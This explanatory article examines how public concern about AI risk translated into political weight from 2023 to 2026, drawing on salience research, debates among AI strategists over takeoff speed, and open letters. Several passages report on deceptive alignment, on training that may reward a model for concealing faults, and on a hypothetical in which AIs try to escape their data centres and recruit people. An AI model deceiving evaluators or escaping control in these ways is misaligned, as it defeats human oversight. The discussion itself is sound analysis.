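# Public concern about AI risk and its political weight, 2023 to 2026

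## Gradual AI takeoff, public concern and political salience

Public concern about AI risk is the worry that people report about what artificial intelligence may do to them or to society. It covers ordinary dangers, such as job losses and fraud, and catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Open letters in 2023 drew wide attention to catastrophic risk, and by the US midterm elections of November 2026 AI had become a subject for pollsters, legislators and campaign donors. How many people worried about AI in those years is a separate question from how much their worry counted in politics.

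The political weight of public concern matters especially to AI strategists, the researchers and advisers who plan for AI far more capable than people. Some of them expected an alarmed public to push governments to act in time. This expectation depended on how quickly they thought AI would improve.

### Gradual and fast takeoff

In AI strategy, "takeoff" is the period in which AI develops abilities far beyond those of humans. In a gradual takeoff, which many writers call slow, this takes years, and AI has large, visible effects on the world before the most dangerous systems exist. In a fast takeoff, it takes hours to months, with little visible warning.

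In a fast takeoff, the public would have almost no role, because voters and legislatures cannot respond within weeks to a danger nobody has yet seen. A gradual takeoff could give them time. If AI systems displaced workers or caused accidents, alarmed citizens could press their representatives, and governments could impose controls while the systems were still weak enough to control. People who thought a gradual takeoff would be safer often had something like this in mind, along with the chance for engineers to learn from weaker systems first.

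This sequence can fail at several points. Years of daily use without a disaster might teach people to dismiss warnings as alarmism, though a bad accident short of catastrophe might instead persuade nearly everyone that AI, like nuclear power, needs heavy safeguards. A society that depends on AI for its work also gives up a good deal by slowing it down. People may also worry about harms they can already see, such as unemployment, and overlook catastrophic ones. It is an open question whether the visible progress of 2023 to 2026 produced the public reaction expected from a gradual takeoff, and the answer depends on what counts as a reaction.

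### Concern, support, salience and electoral effect

"Public concern" about AI can mean four different things, each harder to achieve than the one before. The first is concern itself, the share of people who say AI worries them when a survey asks. Saying so commits respondents to nothing, and the pollster has already raised the subject. The second is support for regulation, the share who say they favor rules on AI when a survey proposes them. This requires an opinion about what government should do, but seldom a decision about what to give up for it.

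Salience is the weight people give an issue compared with other issues, especially when they vote. A person can worry about twenty things and favor laws on all of them, but can rank only one first. Pollsters measure salience mainly in two ways. In an open-ended priority question, they ask people to name the most important problem or issue without offering a list of answers. In an importance rating, they ask how much one named issue matters, so many issues can score high.

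Electoral effect is the hardest to reach and to measure. It is a change in who wins, or by how much, that would not have happened without the issue. Nobody can observe the same election without the issue, so researchers use exit polls (surveys of people who have just voted), comparisons between similar candidates or places, and experiments. Exit polls need particular care because a voter who names AI as a reason for choosing a candidate, but would have chosen that candidate anyway, adds nothing to the electoral effect.

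### What "most important problem" questions measure

Political scientists have long treated answers to the open-ended question as a direct reading of salience. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that the answers mix two things: how much people care about an issue, and how badly it is going. The argument starts from a standard model of how a voter judges a politician:

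U = a + B · Σⱼ bⱼ |Sⱼ − Qⱼ|ˣ + u

U is the voter's liking for the politician. For each issue j, Sⱼ is the position the voter wants, Qⱼ is the politician's position, and bⱼ is the issue's importance to the voter, expressed as a weight. The weights add up to 1. The exponent x sets how steeply the effect of the distance between Sⱼ and Qⱼ grows, and B is negative because distance reduces liking. The term a is a baseline, and u covers everything else.

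Now let Q stand for actual policy or conditions. The distance between what the voter wants and what the voter gets is the size of the problem. An "important problem" is the product of weight and distance, and the most important problem is the issue with the largest product. Take an issue with a weight of 0.9 that is going well, so that its problem score is only 0.1. Its product is 0.09. An issue with a weight of 0.5 that is going badly, at 0.9, scores 0.45 and wins easily, although the voter cares about it less. (The weights in this illustration are for comparison only and do not add up to 1.)

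Wlezien tested the idea on Gallup polls. For 1973 to 2000, two indicators, the state of the US economy and Americans' dislike of Russia, accounted for about 73 percent of the variation in mentions of economic problems and about 68 percent of the variation in mentions of problems that were neither economic nor foreign. In good times, people name other problems. The exact shares should be treated with some caution because there are only 28 yearly observations, but the direction of the relationship matters for a new issue such as AI. Its share of answers can rise because inflation has eased, or fall because a war has begun, even if nobody's view of AI has changed.

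Asking people to name the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem" does not solve the difficulty of measuring importance. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that the two questions produced strikingly similar answers and concluded that a good measure of importance remains elusive. Other changes in wording can matter more. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, found more concern about global warming and the environment when they used a new version of the question.

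Importance ratings have weaknesses of their own. Wlezien reported that choices running from "very important" to "not important at all" hardly separate one issue from another. Even when people rate issues differently, the ratings may not predict their choices well. *New Measures of Issue Salience* (Niemi and Bartels, 1985) examined importance questions from two American election surveys of 1979 and 1980. In theory, voters should give more weight to the issues they call important when they judge candidates, but the new measures showed no such difference. Good Authority, a political science site, also notes that researchers doubt whether stated importance predicts votes. People's behavior, including how they vote, is a better guide than their ratings, and American gun politics is the best-known example.

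### Why majority support can change so little

The General Social Survey has asked Americans since 1972 whether they favor requiring a police permit to buy a gun. Support was at least 70 percent all 25 times it asked through the early 2010s, yet Congress had passed no such law. A common explanation was that opponents felt more strongly. Schuman and Presser (1981) tested this on a national sample in *The Attitude-Action Connection and the Issue of Gun Control* and found that supporters reported slightly more intense feelings than opponents.

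The two sociologists returned to the puzzle with a 2011 survey, described in *The Gun Control Paradox*, in the magazine Contexts. With their wording, 57 percent favored permits and 43 percent opposed them, and supporters again said they felt more strongly. Opponents, however, were more likely to say that a candidate's position on permits mattered to their vote in a congressional election. The widest gap was in past action. Among opponents, 13 percent had both written to a public official and given money to an organization on the issue, compared with 3 percent of supporters. At these rates, a population of 1,000 would include about 56 active opponents and 17 active supporters, although supporters are the majority. Organization seems to explain part of the difference. Of the opponents who had done both, 34 percent said they belonged to the National Rifle Association, compared with 4 percent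 of the other opponents.

These self-reported actions do not show that any legislator gave way to pressure. Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019), in *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*, looked for evidence of this in US Senate votes on guns. Senators serve staggered six-year terms, so on any given vote some are close to re-election while others are years away. Democratic senators, whose party favors gun control, were 7 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to vote for gun rights in the last two years of their terms. Retiring senators and those in safe seats showed no such shift. The shift appeared only in states with enough gun-rights voters to matter, but not so many that senators sided with them throughout their terms.

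A low national ranking does not by itself make an issue powerless. Fewer than 2 percent of Americans named guns as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2017 surveys, yet the issue still carries political weight. Much depends on which side the committed minority takes. Fewer than 3 percent named the environment, and Bouton and colleagues judged that the intense minority on that issue favors regulation. Republican senators became more pro-environment as re-election approached, though only by about 2 points. On abortion, which has committed minorities on both sides, senators' positions did not shift as elections approached. Supporters of AI regulation could therefore gain from a small bloc of determined voters, unless an equally determined bloc forms against them.

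Such a bloc has to last, but public attention often fades. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" in American politics. At first the public ignores a problem, though experts may already be alarmed. Then a dramatic event makes people suddenly alarmed, but also optimistic that the problem can be solved quickly. They gradually learn what they would have to give up to solve it, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements behind it. They grow discouraged, feel threatened or get bored, and their attention moves to a newer issue. The old problem then gets only occasional attention and remains largely unsolved.

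The issue-attention cycle challenges the expectation that public alarm will grow with the danger during a gradual takeoff. Downs held that attention rises and falls in its own pattern, and that conditions are usually far worse before the public takes an interest than by the time it does. The problems most prone to the cycle directly hurt only a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population. They arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and they are not, or are no longer, intrinsically exciting.

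The early harms of AI fit the first two conditions fairly well, since they fall on particular occupations while many other people find the technology useful. The third condition, a lack of excitement, is more doubtful because striking new systems could repeatedly restart the alarm. Catastrophic risk fits poorly because it threatens everyone but has not yet harmed anyone. Downs also gave no fixed length for any stage, which makes the cycle hard to refute, and he allowed that a burst of attention can have lasting effects. The War on Poverty created the federal Office of Economic Opportunity, which kept operating after poverty had faded as a central public issue. A short period of alarm about AI could similarly produce a lasting law or agency.

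### When politicians follow a quiet majority

Most social scientists who study the matter agree that public opinion influences policy, and that the link is stronger on issues the public cares about. Published research, taken together, supports both claims, and the influence remains after researchers account for parties, interest groups and elites. It is harder to say how much salience adds, which Paul Burstein, a sociologist who has reviewed this research, has called a particularly important question. *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues*, a study of immigration and health care in the American states, examines how far policy still departs from majority opinion once an issue has become highly salient. If salience adds only a little, majorities on less salient issues may lose less than the gun case suggests.

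One reason a politician might follow a majority that is hardly paying attention is that voters tend to elect people who already think as they do. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2025) compared 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws with the results of later referendums on the same laws. Legislators had voted with the majority in their district 66 percent of the time. The figure for all laws is probably higher, since citizens had challenged every law in the sample. Neither media attention nor a competitive seat made a reliable difference. When legislators' ideology conflicted with the majority view in their district, they followed their ideology 72 percent of the time.

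On this evidence, a quiet majority gets its way mostly when it has elected people who share its views. That helps less on a new subject such as AI, because voters may not know what a candidate thinks and the candidate may not have decided. Some legislators also misjudge what their voters want. Matsusaka cites experiments in which legislators changed their votes after seeing evidence of constituents' opinions, so a well-publicized poll could have some effect even on an issue that few people rank first.

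Cautious politicians might also side with a quiet majority out of fear. A vote against that majority stays on a legislator's record, and an accident or a rival's advertisement could make voters care about the subject before the next election. If many politicians sided with the majority early for this reason, public concern about AI would affect laws without affecting election results, since no one would lose a seat over it. Matsusaka's results give this idea little support, because legislators who faced closer races, or who could run again, were no more likely to vote as their districts wanted. Bouton and colleagues did find that senators changed their votes as elections approached, but they moved toward intense minorities. The two findings are compatible if the prospect of an election makes politicians attend mainly to the voters who are watching how they vote.

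### An invented example with 1,000 voters

A large majority can have little political influence, as a hypothetical race between two parties shows. Suppose 700 of 1,000 voters favor regulating AI. Only 20 voters rank the issue first, all of them in favor, and 16 of those will vote for Party A regardless. The other 680 supporters will vote on prices, health care or party loyalty. If the Party B candidate opposes regulation, the Party A candidate can gain at most four votes by backing it.

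That leaves four voters who might cross over from Party B. Each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other, so four switches change the margin by eight votes. The 16 loyal voters don't change the general election margin, but they could matter more in Party A's primary, where party loyalty does not settle the choice.

On the other side, suppose that five Party A voters work for AI companies and would leave the party over regulation. Suppose also that the industry pays for advertisements that turn another ten voters against the candidate. These might be about crime or taxes and not mention AI.

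| If the candidate backs regulation | Voters who switch | Change in the candidate's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who rank AI first and are free to move | 4 | +8 |
| Organized opponents | 5 | −10 |
| Voters turned by the opponents' advertising | 10 | −20 |
| Net result | | −22 |

The candidate loses 22 votes of margin, or 2.2 percentage points, by taking the position that 70 percent of voters hold. She would still win a race in which she led by 100 votes, but in a close race she has a reason to stay silent. Most of the loss in this invented example comes from the opposition's money, whereas Bouton and colleagues traced the gun lobby's power to voters. They found that spending on gun regulation was a tiny fraction of what industries such as finance spend. An industry with a large budget could have influence without having many voters on its side.

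If the number of voters who rank AI first rises to 75, and one in five of them can still switch, 15 voters can switch to the candidate and add 30 votes to the margin. That is enough for the candidate to break even if the opposition stays the same. The number of voters who support regulation is still 700.

Suppose, with the other figures unchanged, that a sudden scandal such as an accident before election day would raise the number of voters who rank AI first to 200. Backing regulation would then bring the candidate 40 switchers, which adds 80 votes to her margin. After subtracting the 30 lost to the opposition, she gains 50. Without the accident, she still loses 22. A candidate who cares only about the expected margin should therefore back regulation if she thinks the chance of such an accident is above about 31 percent.

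## What AI strategists expected the public to do

Before 2023, AI strategists disagreed about whether an accident or a striking advance in AI would alarm people in time. Some thought a gradual takeoff would bring years of visible warning. Others thought every warning would leave room for doubt, so most people would wait.

### The missing fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2017) gave the best-known argument for expecting little useful reaction. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. The essay starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with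 smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75 percent of the time when they sat alone, but only 10 percent of the time when two actors beside them pretended not to care.

Yudkowsky's explanation is that people in a group all try to look calm while checking how the others are reacting. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

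Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there would be signs of danger from advanced AI, but no event that everyone would recognise as an alarm. Sceptics can always say that an impressive result only shows the task was easier than people had thought. Many concluded this about chess after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Researchers at the frontier will always find their work difficult, because companies pay them to do what is still difficult. Yudkowsky therefore expected prominent scientists to keep calling the worry premature until very shortly before advanced AI arrived.

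The essay also predicts that any "general social panic" would come by coincidence, perhaps because of a Hollywood film, and would be "focused on relatively trivial dangers". It argues that a disaster would not make institutions competent either. He wrote that a country careless enough to protect all its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords in plain text will not correct course after a hundred million of them leak.

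Yudkowsky's main targets were researchers who wanted to put off work on AI safety. His argument is weaker for voters, because fear of embarrassment matters most when other people are watching. Someone who answers a pollster or marks a secret ballot has little to fear, but a legislator who proposes drastic controls may look foolish. The public could therefore be much more worried than its representatives dare to admit. High concern in surveys would not refute Yudkowsky if people were worried mostly about minor dangers, but open agreement among experts and officials that the time to act had come would count against him. The 2023 statement on extinction, which many leading AI scientists signed, was a partial step towards such agreement, but it set no date and proposed no plan.

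### How much time a slow takeoff would give

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that the political response would depend on how long the takeoff lasted. In a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, governments could try one approach after another, train experts and negotiate treaties, and groups that felt disadvantaged could mount grassroots campaigns. A moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, would leave too little time to build new political systems, so people would have to rely on existing ones. In a fast takeoff, lasting minutes to days, the outcome would depend on preparations already in place.

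Most later writers who spoke of a "slow" takeoff had a few years in mind, which Bostrom would have called moderate, so his hopeful remarks about treaties and long campaigns do not apply to their scenarios. For the moderate case, he imagined cheap digital minds flooding the labor market over several years. Laid-off workers would hold mass protests and press governments for higher unemployment benefits, a guaranteed living wage or special taxes on employers who use digital workers. This upheaval might hinder a sensible response, or it might allow more radical measures than calmer times would.

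Bostrom described people marching over lost jobs, which implies that AI would be a salient issue for at least those workers. Their demands, however, would concern income and do little to keep a dangerous system under control. He was not relying on them, because he thought a slow takeoff improbable and expected an explosive one.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, were more optimistic about the public's response to a slow takeoff, which they defined as one lasting years or decades. They argued that worry about AI safety would spread widely through society during such a takeoff. Because people would see the danger as imminent, support for work on it could match or exceed support for work on climate change, and there might be hundreds of times as much safety work as before. They predicted broad support as well as concern, but the support was for research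 rather than any particular law.

Climate change is a mixed precedent, because the environment has had support on that scale without being a high priority for voters. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also advised strategists to try to make a slow takeoff more likely, but to aim their technical research at a fast one, because far fewer people would be working on safety if takeoff were fast. Strategists who aimed their research this way were leaving much of the work in a slow takeoff to people who had not yet become interested.

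The public can react to AI without alarm. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) expected a "soft takeoff" in which many sectors of society adjust together to small advances. Schools, firms and courts could adapt this way while few voters thought about AI.

### Christiano's prediction and the lesson of Covid

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the economic case for a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before the best one, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the economy. He therefore defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

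World output would have to grow about 19 percent a year to double in four years. At 3 percent a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Output grew far more slowly than 19 percent a year between 2023 and 2026, so by this measure the public reaction in those years came before takeoff had begun. A weak reaction therefore would not refute Christiano's argument, though a strong one would suggest that alarm can arrive earlier than the argument requires.

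In Christiano's slow-takeoff scenario, the most powerful systems appear when the world is already in upheaval and "probably everyone is already freaking out". Policymakers have a few years to understand AI and respond to it, but he warned that people could easily fail without preparation. He thus predicted very wide public concern, but made no claim about how voters would rank AI or whether it would decide an election. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten's account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

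In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he expected world output to stay near its usual trend until AI suddenly killed everyone, which would leave no period of economic upheaval to alarm people. He also doubted that alarm would help. He wrote that the world was in a sense frightened of Covid, yet the US Food and Drug Administration kept working at a leisurely pace, and rich countries were not rushing to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. Politicians responded, but they were not even discussing the measures he would have wanted. He thought people who predicted a public awakening were imagining that everyone else would adopt their favorite policies.

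*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a forum post that looks back on the whole pandemic, draws a less extreme lesson from Covid. It predicts a middling response to AI, neither a ban on AGI nor a complete failure, with a great deal of misinformation as soon as AI affects ordinary politics. It also gives policy little chance of making AGI safe unless governments become far more competent. One pandemic is weak evidence for forecasts this broad. Covid was also killing people from the start, so it is better evidence of what governments do once they are alarmed than of whether a danger that has yet to kill anyone would alarm them.

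### Whether weaker systems would reveal the danger

In 2022 Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, described how the speed of takeoff should affect the choice of research. In a fast takeoff, the danger would never look much more obvious than it already did, so people worried about catastrophe would have to do most of the work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what their developers intend. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems would show many of the same faults before more powerful ones did. Companies would assign many people to work on those faults, and people worried about catastrophe could try to anticipate the problems that companies were likely to neglect.

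Shlegeris hardly mentions the public in this account and made no prediction about polls or elections. In it, engineers respond because their products misbehave. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, an introduction to the Yudkowsky–Christiano debate, likewise treats a slow takeoff as a reason to build up governance and institutions, which is mostly a job for specialists.

One commenter objected that developers would train their systems to hide faults. Companies had begun to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards a model for answers people rate highly. If the raters overlook a fault, the training does not remove it and may reward the model for concealing it. Years of gradual progress would then not make the danger of an AI takeover more obvious.

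One reply was that most machine learning researchers would agree Facebook's news feed was optimized for clicks in a way that displeased people, and that they knew this partly from using it. On this view, wide use of AI would expose small misalignments in the same way, and small catastrophes would expose more. The objector answered that Facebook had changed the feed because people complained, and that companies fix the faults people notice but have little reason to fix the rest.

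If the objector is right, public pressure partly weakens itself, because each complaint removes a visible fault that gave people a reason for alarm. The reply's other example is stronger. Some people had become more worried about an AI takeover simply because they had seen how capable the systems were. Developers have good reason to show what their systems can do, so this source of alarm should remain even if they hide the faults.

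Gradual progress might also make developers less careful. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that people would probably halt a single project that clearly threatened a sudden takeoff, if the arguments against it were easy to follow. When AI abilities grow slowly, researchers seem more likely to take each small step without reconsidering the risk.

By the end of 2022, some strategists were asking whether they should try to slow AI down themselves. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, reported in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people around her had long dismissed the idea, partly because it seemed to require convincing a huge number of people when even AI professors looked impossible to persuade. She answered that societies often hold back valuable technologies, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning.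 For example, US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

Grace argued that if people broadly condemned AI progress, their disapproval would affect which jobs researchers took, what laboratories allowed and which laws countries passed. Of the arguments made before 2023, hers gives public opinion the largest role. It requires people to be concerned and to support restraint, but it does not depend on voters ranking AI as their top issue, because stigma can keep researchers out of a field without an election.

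### Barnett's case against an "inattentive humanity"

In November 2023 Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting, argued that events had already proved the pessimists wrong. He wrote that many stories about AI catastrophe depended on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". In these stories, society notices the danger too late or does little about it, unless people from the AI safety movement intervene. The assumption made sense in Eliezer Yudkowsky's older scenario, where a small team in a basement builds an AI that improves itself within weeks or hours. Barnett thought that scenario had become very unlikely. Companies were releasing powerful systems on a large scale, and he expected governments to regulate them as they had regulated many earlier technologies.

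As evidence, he cited the events of 2023: President Biden's executive order on AI, the UK's AI safety summit, the scientists' statement on extinction, a congressional hearing and talk of legislation, heavy media coverage of language models, and the open letter asking for a pause. All of this happened while AI was still relatively harmless and had almost no effect on the economy. He took the timing as a sign that impressive new language models were the main cause, and that advocates of AI safety had contributed less.

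These events are better evidence of attention among elites than among the public, because none of them is a vote or an opinion poll. The two open letters were also acts of advocacy, which makes them awkward support for the claim that society would respond without advocates.

Barnett gave three reasons to expect governments to take even the difficult parts of the problem seriously. First, people think ahead and often rely on well-informed experts. Second, AI would improve noticeably over years, so researchers could demonstrate and study its failures. Third, people naturally care whether AI kills everyone. Only the third reason concerns public opinion, and it supports expecting concern without showing that anyone will act on it. The gap between concern and action can be wide, as it is with gun permits.

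Barnett asked Oliver Habryka which policies still seemed out of reach. Habryka named tests that would hold up against "deceptive alignment", in which an AI behaves well under examination while pursuing other aims. Barnett replied that he saw a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would adopt, before 2035, safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a simulation, examine its internal workings or use a second model as a lie detector. They might also alter the model's internal settings to make it "drunk" and then question it, or compare many slightly different copies in the hope that one was honest.

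Barnett did not claim that these methods would catch every deception, so his forecast could come true even if the danger remained. He also expected rules to become stricter as AI improved, while popular fear of losing control grew. His forecast therefore implies substantial regulation and rising concern about catastrophic risk as well as about AI in general. He did not say that the fear would produce the regulation through elections, or that voters would rank AI above every other issue.

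Barnett expected regulation to come by default, so he advised the AI safety movement to concentrate on making it good. He preferred careful messages and expert-guided policymaking to broad public campaigns, and worried more about hasty rules than about too few rules. His example was the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which banned people from getting around copy protection even when the copying was legal. Some critics say the law discouraged research on cryptography.

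The advice is in tension with the forecast, because what happens "by default" includes whatever pressure campaigners apply. If they all turned to drafting technical rules, that pressure would disappear, while companies that opposed the rules would have no reason to stop lobbying.

### Incidents that people forget

One of Barnett's examples of the assumption that the public would be inattentive was a scenario that Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, published in 2022. In the scenario, someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people before dying out. Another AI tries to found a cult that will free it from its data center. A medical AI breaks into a large computer cluster and contacts ordinary people to recruit them for an unexplained experiment. People are concerned each time but forget the news as quickly as they forgot an oil spill in the 2010s or a cryptocurrency fraud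 in 2022.

The writer Stefan Schubert found this implausible. He argued that harm from a new, poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year should frighten people much more than an oil spill, which they understand and do not usually take as a sign of many more to come. Barnett thought the events of 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point.

Those events showed that AI could attract attention before it had done great harm, which counts against the view that the public was generally indifferent. But they could not test Hobbhahn's claim that attention would fade after serious incidents, because the incidents he described had not happened by November 2023, and less than a year had passed since the first open letter. Schubert's answer also depends on AI remaining strange to people, which Downs's issue-attention cycle gives some reason to doubt.

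### Lost jobs and the "valley of doom"

The idea of an "AGI awakeness valley of doom", from 2025, gives politics a larger role. It concerns how aware the US government is of the power of AGI, and it includes three ways AI development might slow down. In the first, worries about jobs, children's safety, deepfakes and privacy add up to general distrust. Workers who have lost their jobs, or fear they will, become an important constituency. AI rises on the political agenda, and politicians respond with rules that burden AI companies. Some politicians may act early and help make AI an important issue.

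Concern about extinction could play only a small part in such a coalition, which would affect what the coalition asked for. People angry about automation may want limits on how firms use AI but not object to laboratories developing stronger systems. Bostrom's laid-off workers were in much the same position. Voters could therefore rank AI among their top concerns and still do little to reduce catastrophic risk.

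The second way is for fear of extinction to become strong enough to produce a treaty or strict domestic controls. A "warning shot", meaning a serious accident short of catastrophe, might bring this about, but only if people blamed AI itself. If they blamed terrorists or China, the accident could strengthen the case for building better AI faster. How people interpreted the accident would depend on the ideas already in circulation and on who offered a convincing explanation in the following days and weeks. It would not have to be good evidence of the danger, since public reactions to nuclear accidents have often been out of proportion to the risk.

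In the third way, officials conclude that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would threaten US national security no matter who built it, and they agree with rivals to hold back. This is fragile, because a government that believes it can win the race safely has no reason to agree.

The "valley" comes from combining the three. A government that knows little about AGI may still yield to ordinary worries about jobs, and one that fully understands the danger may take the strongest measures. A government between these two understands how powerful AGI would be but sees China as the main threat. It may race to build AGI and override domestic objections, as governments did with civil liberties during the war on terror. More official awareness could therefore make things worse before it made them better. This is speculative, and security arguments do not always win. Attempts to treat Covid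 as a security emergency failed in parts of the United States because of economic concerns. But it does show why it matters what people are alarmed about, as well as how many are alarmed.

### Whether anyone was counting on voters

Most of these strategists wrote little about parties, campaigns or turnout. The closest to an exception is the "valley of doom" argument, in which politicians come to see slowing AI as a way to win votes. Bostrom described workers protesting in the streets. The others wrote mainly about what researchers, companies and officials would do, and treated public alarm as background. This may be because many of the texts were advice to a small group of specialists on what to work on.

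Christiano and Barnett could therefore still be right even if the issue of AI had no effect on an election. Experts could persuade legislators to restrict AI with little pressure from their districts. This is plausible because Matsusaka found that state legislators mostly followed their own ideology when it conflicted with local opinion. The same finding implies that legislators who distrust regulation could ignore a worried majority, and a theory that relies on expert advice does not obviously explain what would change their minds.

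By 2026 some strategists had stopped assuming that governments would have time to respond. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a new plan for an international deal to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year. The United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown". The plan was meant partly to give governments more time to work out policy. But governments would have to agree to the slowdown first, so the political will to act would have to come before the extra years that were supposed to help produce it.

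## Open letters, petitions and protests

Campaigners began trying to build political will for a slowdown in March 2023, when more than a thousand people signed a public letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems. Over the next three and a half years, scientists, celebrities, unions and the companies' own employees signed further appeals, and small groups held protests with similar demands. The appeals are good evidence that many experts were alarmed and that journalists noticed. They are much weaker evidence of what ordinary voters thought, because a few hundred famous signatories can make the news whether or not the public agrees with them.

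### The letter asking for a pause

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The institute's co-founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The letter's signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the developers would not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose it.

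Much of the argument was about timing. OpenAI had written that it might be important "at some point" to get an independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories agreed and said that point had come. Yudkowsky thought no event would settle when the danger was close enough to act on, and the signatories were trying to settle it by declaration. Fortune (2023) reported that they also wanted governments to make developers liable for harm, fund more safety research and create new regulators.

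The threshold would have been hard to apply. The letter referred to systems more powerful than GPT-4, but the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) referred to models "larger than GPT-4". A smaller model with better training may outperform a larger one, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size. A company could have kept training and denied that it had crossed the line. The FAQs did make clear that the request was narrow, since existing products would have stayed on the market and most AI research would have continued.

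More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by the time Fortune covered it, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. Bengio's research institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune's article appeared. None of the leading laboratories later announced the pause the letter called for, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

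The public was more receptive. In early April 2023, the polling firm YouGov asked more than 20,000 American adults about the pause in one of its own daily questions. After telling them that more than a thousand technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", it asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Sixty-nine percent supported it. With other wordings, YouGov found support of about 60 percent.

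The first question included an argument for a pause and mentioned its backing by a thousand experts, but included no argument against it. "Some kinds of AI development" is also vaguer than the letter's demand. Even so, support stayed near 60 percent when the wording changed, so most Americans probably had no objection to a pause. The pollsters did not ask what people would give up for a pause or whether the issue would affect their vote.

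### One sentence about extinction

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" and compared this risk to pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the introduction was more than twice as long as the statement.

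Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the three leading laboratories, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI. Bengio signed again, alongside Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

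None of the three laboratory heads had signed the pause letter. The new statement was easier for them to sign because it committed them to nothing, whereas the pause would have stopped their most valuable work for six months. A "global priority" could mean a treaty, a research budget or a licensing system, and the signatories did not have to agree on which.

The Center for AI Safety kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and also knows that everyone else does, as with Yudkowsky's fire alarm. The statement made the risk of extinction less embarrassing to mention. After May 2023, a minister or journalist who raised it could point out that people building the technology had signed the statement,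 although signing did not commit them to any action.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In an October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". This demand went much further than the pause letter, which had asked for six months, because the ban had no fixed end date.

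More than 700 people initially signed the open letter urging an end to the pursuit of superintelligence. They included Prince Harry, the entrepreneur Richard Branson and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The total soon passed 50,000, and the Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Within weeks, the Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates.

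The first few hundred signatures in these totals were mostly from prominent people the organizers had gathered before the launch, and the rest came mainly from the public. Some members of the public signed through the campaign group Ekō, which seemed to check identities less strictly but whose signatures also counted toward the total, according to *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025). The total is large for an AI petition, but it is a tiny share of the people who could have signed online from any country, and it doesn't show how many signers vote in any one place.

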